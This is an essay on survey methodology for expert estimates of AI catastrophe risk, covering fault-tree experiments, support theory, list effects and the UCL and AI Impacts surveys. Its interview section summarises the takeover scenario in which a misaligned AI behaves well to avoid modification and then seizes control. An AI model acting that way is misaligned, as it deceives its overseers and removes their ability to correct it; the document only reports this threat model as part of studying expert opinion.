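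The first pruned tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, to which the full-tree group had given a total of 39.0%. If students had kept those causes in mind, they would have put them under "other", raising it from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose only to 14.0%, so "other" gained 6.2 of the 39.0 missing points, about a sixth, and the rest went to the three branches still listed. On the second pruned tree, "other" gained 14.9 of the 53.3 missing points, a little over a quarter.

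On the first pruned tree, the students gave battery, fuel and engine almost exactly the same relative proportions as on the full tree, roughly 50 to 36 to 14. On the second pruned tree, the proportions changed somewhat, with ignition nearly level with the starting system. So people can compare the listed items fairly consistently and still badly misjudge how much lies outside the list.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. A short list can apparently lower people's estimate of the total risk as well as distort how they divide it among causes. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance when it was presented as two separate branches, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

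They repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and gave 44.1% to the starting system, ignition, mischief and "other" together. Another 16 saw the first pruned tree and gave "other" 21.5%, less than half of what it should have been. Slovic and colleagues write that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople.

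That judgment seems slightly harsh. The mechanics moved 15.5 of the 38.1 points they should have moved to "other", or 41%, compared with 16% for students given the same tree. The groups, of 13 and 16 people, are too small for the difference to be reliable, but later work found a similar pattern. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

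Expertise helps, but there is reason to expect it to help less in a catastrophe survey. Mechanics have seen many cars that would not start and found out what was wrong with them, while no AI researcher has had that kind of practice with existential catastrophes.

### Why the missing causes stay missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low figures under "other". The first, availability, is that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause nobody has mentioned comes to mind less easily. The second, ambiguity, is that someone who remembers a missing cause may put it under a listed branch that sounds close enough, for example by counting a loose cable as a battery problem. The third, credibility, is that people may assume that whoever drew the diagram knew about cars and included the important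 causes. To separate these explanations, they varied how credible the cover story was and, in another part of the experiment, observed which causes people came up with themselves.

All three could affect answers to a survey about AI. Ambiguity is a particular problem there because the scenarios overlap much more than battery and fuel pump faults do. Credibility matters too, because respondents can reasonably trust the researchers to have listed the main scenarios. If they do, their answers partly repeat the researchers' opinion and aren't independent evidence for the list.

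### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such results. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability that hypothesis H is true rather than the alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

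where *s* is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If someone breaks H into two parts that do not overlap, H₁ and H₂, the theory says that

s(H) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

In the unpacking effect, people find more support for the parts of a category together than for the category as a whole, either because the parts remind them of possibilities they had forgotten or because mentioning a possibility makes it more prominent.

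Splitting a category can change the judged probability of an accident even when the respondent learns nothing new about accidents. Suppose "accident" has a support of 3 and "any other cause" a support of 7. The judged probability of an accident is 3 / (3 + 7) = 30%. If a researcher splits "accident" into market crashes, power failures and faulty weapons, with a combined support of 5, the probability rises to 5 / (5 + 7), about 42%. If the researcher splits only "any other cause", and its support rises from 7 to 12, the probability of an accident falls to 3 / (3 + 12) = 20%.

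In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Their average estimate for natural causes as a whole was 58%. When asked about the parts, they gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

The higher figure was more accurate here. According to mortality statistics that Slovic and colleagues reprint, disease accounted for about 92% of deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide in the 1970s. The unpacking effect is therefore evidence that the description matters, but it is not a guide to which description to trust. Researchers can look up the answer for causes of death, but not for the end of humanity.

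Tversky and Koehler also found that the sum of the parts exceeds the whole by less when people estimate frequencies, such as how many deaths out of a given number, than when they estimate probabilities. Asking for frequencies is unlikely to solve the problem completely, though. The fault-tree question asked for them (delays out of every 100), and people still left most of the missing probability out of "other".

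Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997). The original version treated the support for "H₁ or H₂", named together in one question, as equal to the sum of the two supports. In the revised version it can be lower:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Someone who reads "war or misuse" may treat the two as a single idea, or may estimate one and add too little for the other. If researchers merge the categories by adding each respondent's figures for war and misuse, the sum correctly totals that person's answers, but the person might well have given a lower figure to one question about both.

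The 2020 survey asked respondents to divide 100%, so unpacking could move probability between scenarios but could not raise the total. The list had three versions of AI takeover and one entry each for war and misuse, which on this theory would shift probability towards takeover.

Researchers are still finding the effect in new settings. In the first study in *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), people estimated higher carbon dioxide emissions from travel when the description broke the emissions down into components. The breakdown had no direct effect on whether people would switch to another means of transport. Because people estimated a quantity rather than a probability, the study extends the original experiments more than it replicates them.

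### Examples that lower the total

Naming parts of an event does not always make it seem more likely. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that naming typical examples of a category made no difference to its judged probability, while naming atypical ones lowered it. For example, people consider death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", though both descriptions cover the same deaths.

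Sloman and colleagues attribute this to how people understand a category. Someone who reads "disease" already thinks of typical cases such as cancer and heart disease, so naming them adds nothing. Naming cirrhosis draws attention to a case with little support, and adding "any other disease" doesn't bring cancer and heart disease back to mind. Support theory as Tversky and Koehler formulated it cannot account for this, because it implies that more detail should never reduce support.

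Detail can also backfire by making an event seem less likely. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that unpacking often had this effect, especially when the details were already easy to bring to mind. They argue that a longer description is harder to process, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. This could easily apply to experts, since a researcher who has read *Superintelligence* still has to read three lines about it on a questionnaire but gains no new ideas from them.

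These experiments put the examples inside one question about the whole category, so they do not contradict the result for natural causes, where the total came from adding up separate answers. But they do mean that a catch-all category is hard to word well. Respondents may give "other" less probability when it is followed by two far-fetched examples than when it stands alone, and a researcher who added the examples to be helpful could not tell from the answers that this had happened.

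### The pull towards an even split

Support theory concerns what a description brings to mind, but the number of options on the list can also influence the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people start by giving every listed option an equal probability, which they call the "ignorance prior". People then adjust these probabilities to fit their beliefs, but not enough. The answers therefore depend on how the researcher has divided up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

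Researchers can test whether a list affects people's estimates by asking different groups about the same possibilities, divided differently. One group might see "war", "accident" and "other", while another sees "nuclear war", "war without nuclear weapons", "accident" and "other". If people divide the probability evenly among the options, war gets 33% in the first group and 50% in the second. If the second group's total for war is higher and only the list differs between the groups, the list caused the difference.

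Fox and Clemen ran five studies. In the first two, partition dependence appeared both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. In the next two, it was weaker when people knew more about the subject. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias too, although eliciting probabilities is part of their profession. Fox and Clemen conclude that availability, ambiguity and participants' guesses about what the researcher wants cannot fully explain the bias.

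The wording of a question can suggest a set of possibilities even without a printed list. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which set out to repeat experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, gives a weather example. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week suggests two possibilities, so an even split gives Sunday a probability of 1/2. Asking which day will be the hottest suggests seven, so an even split gives Sunday 1/7, even though the event is the same. Presumably an open question about how AI might cause a catastrophe also leads respondents to divide up the possibilities, but each does so in their own way and the researchers never see the divisions.

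A simple formula makes the size of the effect easier to see. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted combination of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the options are equally likely. In simplified form, with *n* options on the list and a weight *w* on the even split:

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

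The table uses an invented weight of 0.2 and shows how the same belief turns into different answers.

| Options on the list | Answer if the belief is 50% | Answer if the belief is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.8% |
| 6 | 43.3% | 4.1% |
| 12 | 41.7% | 2.5% |

When the list grows from 2 options to 12, the probability given to the likely scenario falls by about a sixth. The probability given to the unlikely scenario is more than four times as high on the shortest list as on the longest, and on every list it is at least two and a half times the actual belief. If the model is even roughly right, estimates for rare scenarios depend most on the questionnaire.

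But the formula cannot hold with the same weight for everyone. The lowest overall probability of an AI-related catastrophe in the 2020 survey was 0.1%. If that respondent was dividing 100% between "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", an even split would give each 50%, so the weight on the even split was at most 0.2%. People used to thinking about tiny risks may not start from an even split when the question is yes or no. The experiments give little guidance on this because they covered subjects such as cars and common causes of death, not events that have never happened.

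### How even were the answers in 2020?

The means for the five named scenarios were all close to 16.7%, the share each option would get in an even split. The three takeover scenarios, which made up half of the list, together received 49%. Someone who knew only the number of options could have predicted these results.

The figure for "other" fits less well. It was 25%, clearly more than an even share, whereas the students with the pruned trees gave "other" much less than they should have. Respondents who considered unlisted scenarios important could evidently use the option. The fault-tree results suggest that the 25% may still be too low.

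The best evidence against an even split is that most individual answers are far from even. The list may still have pulled answers partway toward an even split, but the formula limits the weight *w* of that pull. A quarter of respondents gave superintelligence 5% or less. With six options, the even split alone contributes *w* × 16.7% to an answer, so for these people *w* was at most 0.3. For anyone who gave a scenario 70%, *w* was at most 0.36, even if they privately considered that scenario certain. These answers are equally compatible with no pull at all.

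A weight of 0.3 would hardly change the published means for the named scenarios, because they are already close to an even split, but it would matter for a different list. If the survey had combined the takeover scenarios into one and offered four options (takeover, war, misuse and "other"), the same beliefs would have produced a takeover share of about 42%. If it had offered eight options, five of them versions of takeover, the share would have been about 53%. The 11-point difference would have come entirely from how finely the researchers divided takeover.

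The means could also be even without any bias from the list. Clarke and his co-authors chose scenarios that were already prominent in the field, so each had supporters among the people they invited. If those groups of supporters are about equally large and equally convinced, their strong disagreement averages out to look like indifference. Because everyone saw the same list, the data can't be used to tell this apart from a moderate pull towards an even split.

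### The same question with and without a list

The studies discussed so far compare one list with another. Survey researchers have also run split-sample experiments that compare a list with no list, giving a random half of respondents a closed question and the other half an open one.

Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott ran a deliberately extreme test in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They asked Americans what the most important problem facing the country was. The closed version of the question offered four problems that few people would have named themselves: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. It also told respondents they could name a different problem.

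These four problems together accounted for 2.4% of the answers in the open version and 60% in the closed version. The share of answers naming the quality of public schools rose from about 1% to 32%. Most people picked from the list even though the invitation to name something else was clear enough.

A second experiment led Schuman and Scott to doubt that open questions reveal what people really think. It asked about the most important national or world events of the past 50 years. Only 1.4% named the invention of the computer in the open version, but about 30% chose it when it was on the list. Many people probably consider the computer very important but do not think of an invention when asked for an event. Open questions also limit the answers, because respondents give the kind of answer they think the researcher wants.

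Less extreme lists have shown the same thing. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Stanley Presser report that 16% named crime as the country's most important problem in an open question, and 35% chose it from a list. One possible reason is that people think of crime as a local problem until they see it on a list of national ones. Schuman and Presser also asked an open version of a standard question about what people most want from a job, and more than half of the answers fell outside the five options on the original list.

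Each of these respondents picked one answer, so the percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. Still, both kinds of error are plausible in a survey about catastrophes. People can support a listed scenario that they would never have thought of themselves, and an open question can miss a scenario that respondents take seriously but do not think the question covers. For example, some respondents may not consider a slow decline of institutions a "catastrophe" until they see it described as one.

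Respondents to the 2020 survey wrote their "other" answers after reading five named scenarios, so they were adding to a list rather than answering an open question. If they considered a scenario close to one on the list, they had little reason to describe it. The themes Martin found in these answers show what respondents thought was missing from that list, and a different list would probably have led to different themes.

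### What reclassification cannot recover

The fault trees allow a direct test of reclassification, because the full-tree group shows how people answer when the missing branches are listed. Suppose the 29 students with the first pruned tree had explained in writing what they meant by "other", and a perfect coder had moved every point that belonged to the starting system, the ignition system or mischief into its proper category. At most 14.0 points could have moved, because that was the total in "other", whereas the students with the full tree gave those three branches 39.0 points.

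Better coding cannot close this gap. Most of the missing probability is under battery, fuel and engine, and coders have no written answer showing that it belongs elsewhere. For the mechanics, a coder could move at most 21.5 points, compared with the 38.1 that the full-tree group gave to the missing branches.

Merging categories after a survey also fails to show how people would have answered a shorter questionnaire. If a researcher takes the full-tree answers and combines the same three branches with "other", the new catch-all category correctly adds up to 46.8%, but students who saw the shorter list gave it 14.0%.

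The same applies to the takeover range in the 2020 survey. Its ends, 49% and 74%, are the lowest and highest totals a coder could get from the existing answers, but they don't limit how the same researchers would have answered a different list. A list with a single takeover option might have produced less than 49%. A list that named the takeover variants respondents had to write in themselves might have drawn probability from war and misuse as well as from "other", which could in principle have raised the total above 74%.

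Reclassification can correct a coding mistake or show how a total depends on a definition, as long as the result is described as a new sorting of old answers. It cannot show how respondents would have answered if given a different list, so finding that out requires asking people again.

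## One open question put to thousands of AI researchers

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and had them answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk. Less than a year earlier, the research project AI Impacts had asked a similar group for probabilities, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. Each team has criticised the other's survey. The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict, but the 3% depends heavily on how the UCL team drew up its codebook.

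### Who answered

To find researchers, the UCL team collected 43,325 articles from four AI-related sections of arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. The articles dated from January 2020 to February 2024 and had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of these authors, picked at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment. In all, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 completed surveys from people who had given consent, 3,718 of whom had written something in the box.

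The respondents work in 92 countries, and 77% are at universities or research organisations. "AI researcher" here means anyone who had co-authored a paper in those four sections, including social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it as a tool.

### From 65 codes to 51

The team first tried topic-modelling software, which groups texts automatically by shared language, but found it unhelpful and coded the answers by hand. One researcher read 10% of the answers, or about 370, and came up with 65 codes under 35 broader ones. After discussing these, the team settled on 51 codes and applied them to all the answers. One of the 51 was for answers that did not address the question, and another was for answers that fitted no category.

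Each answer could get up to three codes, although the question asked for only one thing. The published percentages add up to about 137%. Since no answer can have more than two extra codes, at least 18% of the answers must have more than one code. The 3% therefore includes people who mentioned existential risk alongside another worry, so it is not quite the share who were "most worried" about it.

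The published table has 50 rows but leaves out "uncategorised", so readers can't tell how many answers fitted no category. That number would have been a useful check on the codebook.

O'Donovan and colleagues give no figure for coder agreement and do not describe a second person coding the same answers separately. The published summary of the companion report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), doesn't mention such a check either. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the primary coder, Ananya Karanam, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She argues that the team's knowledge of current debates about AI let it spot nuances that software might have missed. That is plausible, but a second coder with the same knowledge might have defined the categories differently, which matters a lot for small categories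 because one percentage point is only 37 answers.

The categories can be hard to tell apart, as the two largest show. "Malicious use" means intentional harm by criminals or members of the public, and "misuse" means incorrect or inappropriate use. But the team's example of misuse is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific case, so it was often unclear who would misuse AI or whether they would mean to do harm. She says "misuse" can be a catch-all in debates about AI, and it may have been one here too.

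### Which answers are about existential risk?

Malicious use was the most common category, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Next were the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%), general effects on society (5.2%), hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues call this ranking a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology".

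Several other codes cover closely related worries, though. The table includes "safety", which is an obvious candidate for the same group.

| Code | Share of answers | The team's description | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causes catastrophic or irreversible harm | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI matches human values and stays under control | High-stakes decisions made with AI that may not be "aligned with our interests" |
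| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AI becomes sentient or far more intelligent than people | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Automation costs people their agency or meaning | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is usually taken to mean a system that can do most tasks at least as well as people.)

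The first four codes together cover between 4.0% and 10.4% of the answers, depending on how much they overlap. At 10.4%, a category combining them would rank second, just behind malicious use.

Adding disempowerment to existential risk is easy to defend. The example answer describes humanity losing its power for good, or something close to it, and AI Impacts counts severe and permanent disempowerment together with extinction. The merged category's share would be 3.4% to 4.4%. Some answers under the disempowerment code may describe something milder, because the code's description also covers people who no longer find meaning in their work.

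Alignment and control is a harder case. A bank could make high-stakes loan decisions with an AI system that does not serve its customers' interests, but this would not cause extinction. The team's separate code "human in the loop" covers nearly the same worry, since its example is about delegating important decisions to algorithms with little human involvement. Including alignment makes sense if the category means "AI systems escape human control", but not if it means "AI kills everyone". Merging existential risk, alignment and disempowerment gives a share between 4.0% and 8.4%.

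The case for adding "advanced AI" is the weakest. The respondent who found AGI "the most interesting one" named no harm, and someone who worries about sentient systems may fear harm to the systems themselves. If this code belongs in the group, so does "safety", where the respondent quoted as an example at least wrote that something could go wrong. The five codes together total at most 12.0%.

Rereading the answers would be better than merging whole codes. Even if no answer falls under more than one code, the five codes contain fewer than 450 answers, most of them probably a sentence or two long. Two people could sort them in a day by whether the respondent describes extinction, a loss of control, both or neither.

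Some answers outside these five codes also describe catastrophes. The example for "environment" is an answer about AI's carbon footprint making global warming worse "to the point society fails". The team classified this civilisational collapse by its cause. An answer about terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon would presumably be classified under malicious use. By contrast, the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers included misuse and war among its five scenarios for existential catastrophe. The 3.4% covers roughly what that survey called takeover, and leaves out catastrophes that people cause with AI.

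Searching for keywords would not solve the problem. The example answer for malicious use mentions rogue superintelligent AI and two fictional killer computers, HAL 9000 and Skynet, only to say that the respondent is *not* worried about them.

Existential risk is still not the leading worry. At least 88% of the answers fall outside the group, whichever codes it includes, and the categories about harmful or careless use would form a much larger group if merged in the same way. The team was right to use fine categories, but it is a mistake to quote one of them as the total for a broader subject.

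### What the overlaps reveal

O'Donovan and colleagues combined four codes about how people use AI: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Nearly 25% of the answers have at least one of these codes. The four separate shares add up to 26.8%, about 2 points more, because some answers have more than one of the codes.

This overlap is small. If existential risk, alignment, advanced AI and disempowerment overlap to the same degree, together they cover nearly 10% of the answers, close to the upper bound. They may well overlap more, since someone who writes about rogue AI taking over describes both a failure of control and an existential risk.

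The team also joined existential risk and alignment in one comparison. Of the researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 5% worried about "existential risk/alignment", compared with 1% of those who disagree. It is not clear that these figures describe a merged category. About 51% of respondents said AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, so together the two groups contribute

0.51 × 5% + 0.24 × 1% ≈ 2.8%

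of all respondents. A merged category must have at least 4.0%, because alignment has that much alone. The remaining 25%, who neither agreed nor disagreed, would have to supply at least 1.2 points, which means that about 5% of them had this worry, as many as among the believers in AGI. If the two codes did not overlap at all, the figure for this undecided group would be an implausible 18%. So either nearly every answer about existential risk also got the code for alignment, or the 5% and 1% apply to a single code. For existential risk alone, the undecided group would come out at about 2.4%, neatly between the other two.

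Either way, the comparison shows that the 3% depends on who answers. The figure would probably have been higher if the sample had included more people who expect AGI. Karanam reports that the share was about the same in universities and in industry, so the large number of academics in the sample probably didn't lower it.

### A worry in the box and a tick on a list

The researchers also answered a closed question about the harms of AI, which used a list from a survey of the British public. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% selected misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% an increase in cybercrime. In their answers to the open question, 8.8% wrote about misinformation, 4.0% about privacy and 0.9% about fraud.

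Part of this gap is the usual effect of giving respondents a list, but the two questions also had different rules. Respondents could tick as many harms as they liked, but were asked to write in the box only the one thing that worried them most. Someone could therefore tick misinformation and write about jobs without being inconsistent.

Most of the AI researchers had ticked misinformation on the list, so the 8.8% who wrote about it are only some of those concerned about it. Similarly, the 3.4% for existential risk is the share who wrote about it when they had room for one worry, and the share who are worried about it could be much larger. The ratio for misinformation can't be used to estimate how many are worried about existential risk, because misinformation is a familiar problem that most people would recognise on a list.

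### The median of 5%

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. They randomly assigned respondents different versions of many questions to test how much the wording mattered.

The basic version of the extinction question asked how likely AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, 1,321 researchers answered this version in 2023. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. A second version added "within the next 100 years"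 and also had a median of 5%.

A third version covered extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median was 10%. The medians are in the wrong order, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. One explanation, from support theory, is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Round numbers may exaggerate the effect. If most people choose between answers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

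All respondents also estimated the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median was again 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, about the 2024 survey round. Its headline describes researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

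### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%. Three of them write "extinction" in the answer box, and the other 97 write about misinformation or jobs. The median probability is 5%, and 3% of the researchers name extinction. Now suppose three researchers put the chance at 90% and the rest put it at zero. If three people again write "extinction", the share is still 3%, but the median is 0%. The share of people who name a risk is compatible with almost any median probability, so readers can't use either figure to confirm or refute the other.

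One person could also give both kinds of answer. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks it will probably not happen. The same researcher may consider misinformation certain, because it already exists, and may feel able to do something about it.

Still, the two results are in some tension. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and someone who ranked their worries by expected deaths would hardly put bias or hype first. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi noticed a similar tension within the 2023 survey, where stated concern seemed low for people who gave extinction a 10% chance. Thezvi writes that anyone who believed in such a chance ought to feel "extreme" concern.

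Most people don't rank their worries by expected deaths, and the basic question had no deadline, so some respondents may have been thinking of events centuries away. Alternatively, the 5% may be a number people give when asked for one in a survey, but which plays little part in how they otherwise think about AI. The UCL result fits either explanation. It is good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, but weak evidence of how likely they consider it.

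The AI Impacts survey also found that more than half of respondents thought AI deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern for worsening misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality. AI Impacts reports that at least a third said the same of each of eleven listed scenarios, and of "other". The two surveys agree fairly well on the more immediate harms.

### The dispute over asking for probabilities

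O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey's whole approach. They argue that asking AI researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also argue that the results hide the diversity and uncertainty among researchers, and that the question leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

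Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied to such criticism in October 2025 in the organization's *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She does not claim that the answers are reliable forecasts, but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The second is that governments have to bet on some view of the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, and she argues that it is better to have the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

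Her first reason holds even if 5% is a poor estimate of the actual risk, but it doesn't require probabilities, since the roughly 126 people who wrote about existential risk in the UCL survey disprove the same claim. Her second reason does require them, because a government can't learn from a list of worries how likely any of them is. As for hiding diversity, the spread of the answers shows how much researchers disagree about the size of the risk, but not which scenarios they have in mind. An open question is more useful for finding that out.

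Grace also considers the UCL survey weaker in most relevant ways. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but they count everyone who started, and the 4,260 surveys they analysed are 4.3% of the people invited. If only completed surveys count, AI Impacts still has the higher rate, at about 14% to UCL's 5%. Grace complains that the UCL team did not explain how it chose its population, but the 2026 paper now describes this in detail. She also notes that the team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Missing consent presumably explains this.

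A low response rate matters if the people who answer have different opinions from those who don't. In an extreme example, the audience at the Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers, and the study attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to reply, but report no attempt to measure the effect.

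AI Impacts took more precautions. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it paid respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Most tellingly, when Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, their median was also 5%, so committed AI safety researchers are very unlikely to explain the result.

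This answers the charge of bias, but it doesn't show that the number is informative. A 5% estimate from someone who can't remember ever thinking about the subject is weak evidence about the future of humanity. Grace herself discusses an experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual way.

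Grace doubts that her respondents meant such a small risk. Someone who believed in a tiny risk and was rounding to a whole number would have chosen 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many others gave 10% or more. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that lower answers are not necessarily better. These points are reasonable, but if the effect is even partly real, the form of the question can matter far more than how the answers are coded.

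Grace concedes that the event definition is a further weakness. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" combines outcomes that the UCL team coded separately, and nobody knows how respondents divided their 5% between them. Several respondents wrote about outcomes other than literal extinction in the comment boxes, which she takes as some evidence that extinction accounts for only a small part of the 5%. She also suspects that "extinction" brings different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so a headline that shortens the question to "risk of extinction" may misrepresent what people were worried about.

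## Interviews and comments that show what experts count as a catastrophe

A survey respondent who gives 5% to "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" usually has no chance to say which of the two they meant, but an interviewer can ask. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 people working on AI safety, held between March 2023 and February 2024 for the research non-profit FAR AI. McLean asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how it would most likely do so, and how probable that was. Most of them used the term in the philosopher Toby Ord's sense, which includes outcomes where humanity survives but permanently loses its potential, so many of the answers weren't about extinction.

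### Seven out of seventeen

The most common theme was takeover by a misaligned AI. In the usual version, an AI agent has different goals from its operator. It may behave well at first so that nobody modifies it, but it then seizes control. Seven respondents accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it.

Misuse also came up several times, and one respondent considered the misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download, an existential threat. Other respondents described slower or less violent outcomes:

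- Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, worried most about extreme inequality. If AI can do everything people can do, their labour no longer guarantees them a minimum income.
- Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, described a collapse of trust. AI systems that don't follow social and legal rules spread through banking and law, people stop relying on these institutions, and the economy breaks down. She compared it to a bank run.
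- Daniel Filan, a PhD candidate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, expected AI systems to run the economy until it no longer made sense for humans to be in charge. People would then live in something like a wildlife preserve. "We get Australia," as Filan put it.

Of the 17 people interviewed, 7 accepted the takeover story and considered it important enough to bring up, and 2 rejected it. The other 8 may have held either view, because McLean didn't raise every topic in every interview, and he warns that his counts are minimums. The number who accepted the story therefore lies between 7 and 15, or 41% to 88% of the group.

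The count also depends on what McLean classed as takeover. He put Filan's wildlife preserve under "other disaster scenarios", but AI systems make the important decisions in that scenario, so Clarke and Martin's 2021 definition of takeover could well include it. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, one of the two who rejected the takeover story, argued that language models usually understand what people want from a few words. He still considered a takeover possible if a human ordered it, for example if North Korea told an AI to kill everyone in the United States. Someone coding by outcome could count this answer as takeover, but someone coding by cause would count it as misuse.

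### Belrose's one percent and five percent

Belrose gave takeover a probability of around 1%. She gave around 5% to a future in which extreme inequality becomes locked in, which she thought could curtail humanity's potential or even be a "fate worse than death". Her total for the two depends mostly on whether the second future counts as a catastrophe:

P(takeover or inequality) = P(takeover) + P(inequality) − P(both)

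| What counts as the catastrophe | Total | Takeover's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover only | 1% | 100% |
| Either one, if they never occur together | 6% | 17% |
| Either one, if every takeover also locks in inequality | 5% | 20% |
| Either one, if they never occur together and only 3 of the 5 points for inequality are permanent (invented) | 4% | 25% |

Adding the two figures gives 6%. That total is valid only if the two futures do not overlap, both probabilities are unconditional and cover the same period, and all of the inequality behind the 5% is bad and lasting enough to meet the event definition. The first assumption is doubtful, because Belrose expected any takeover to come from a military AI. A small elite could use such a system to secure its wealth and later lose control of it, which would put that future in both categories. But the overlap could lower the total by at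 most 1 point, while the event definition could lower it by up to 5. The 6% also leaves out misuse and anything else she might have counted.

Whether inequality is permanent enough to count as a catastrophe is disputable. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* illustrates estimates that Christiano published in 2023, including a 46% chance that humanity "irreversibly" messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. One commenter considered a thousand years under a cruel dictator clearly bad but not irreversible if the long-run future would still almost certainly be good. By that standard, an oligarchy that eventually ended would not count either, so part of Belrose's 5% might have to be excluded.

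Christiano's own figures can be added together because he worded them so that they could not overlap: 22% for takeover, 9% for *additional* extinction risk, and 15% for messing up the future in some *other* way. Belrose was answering questions in a conversation and had not been asked for figures that could be added together.

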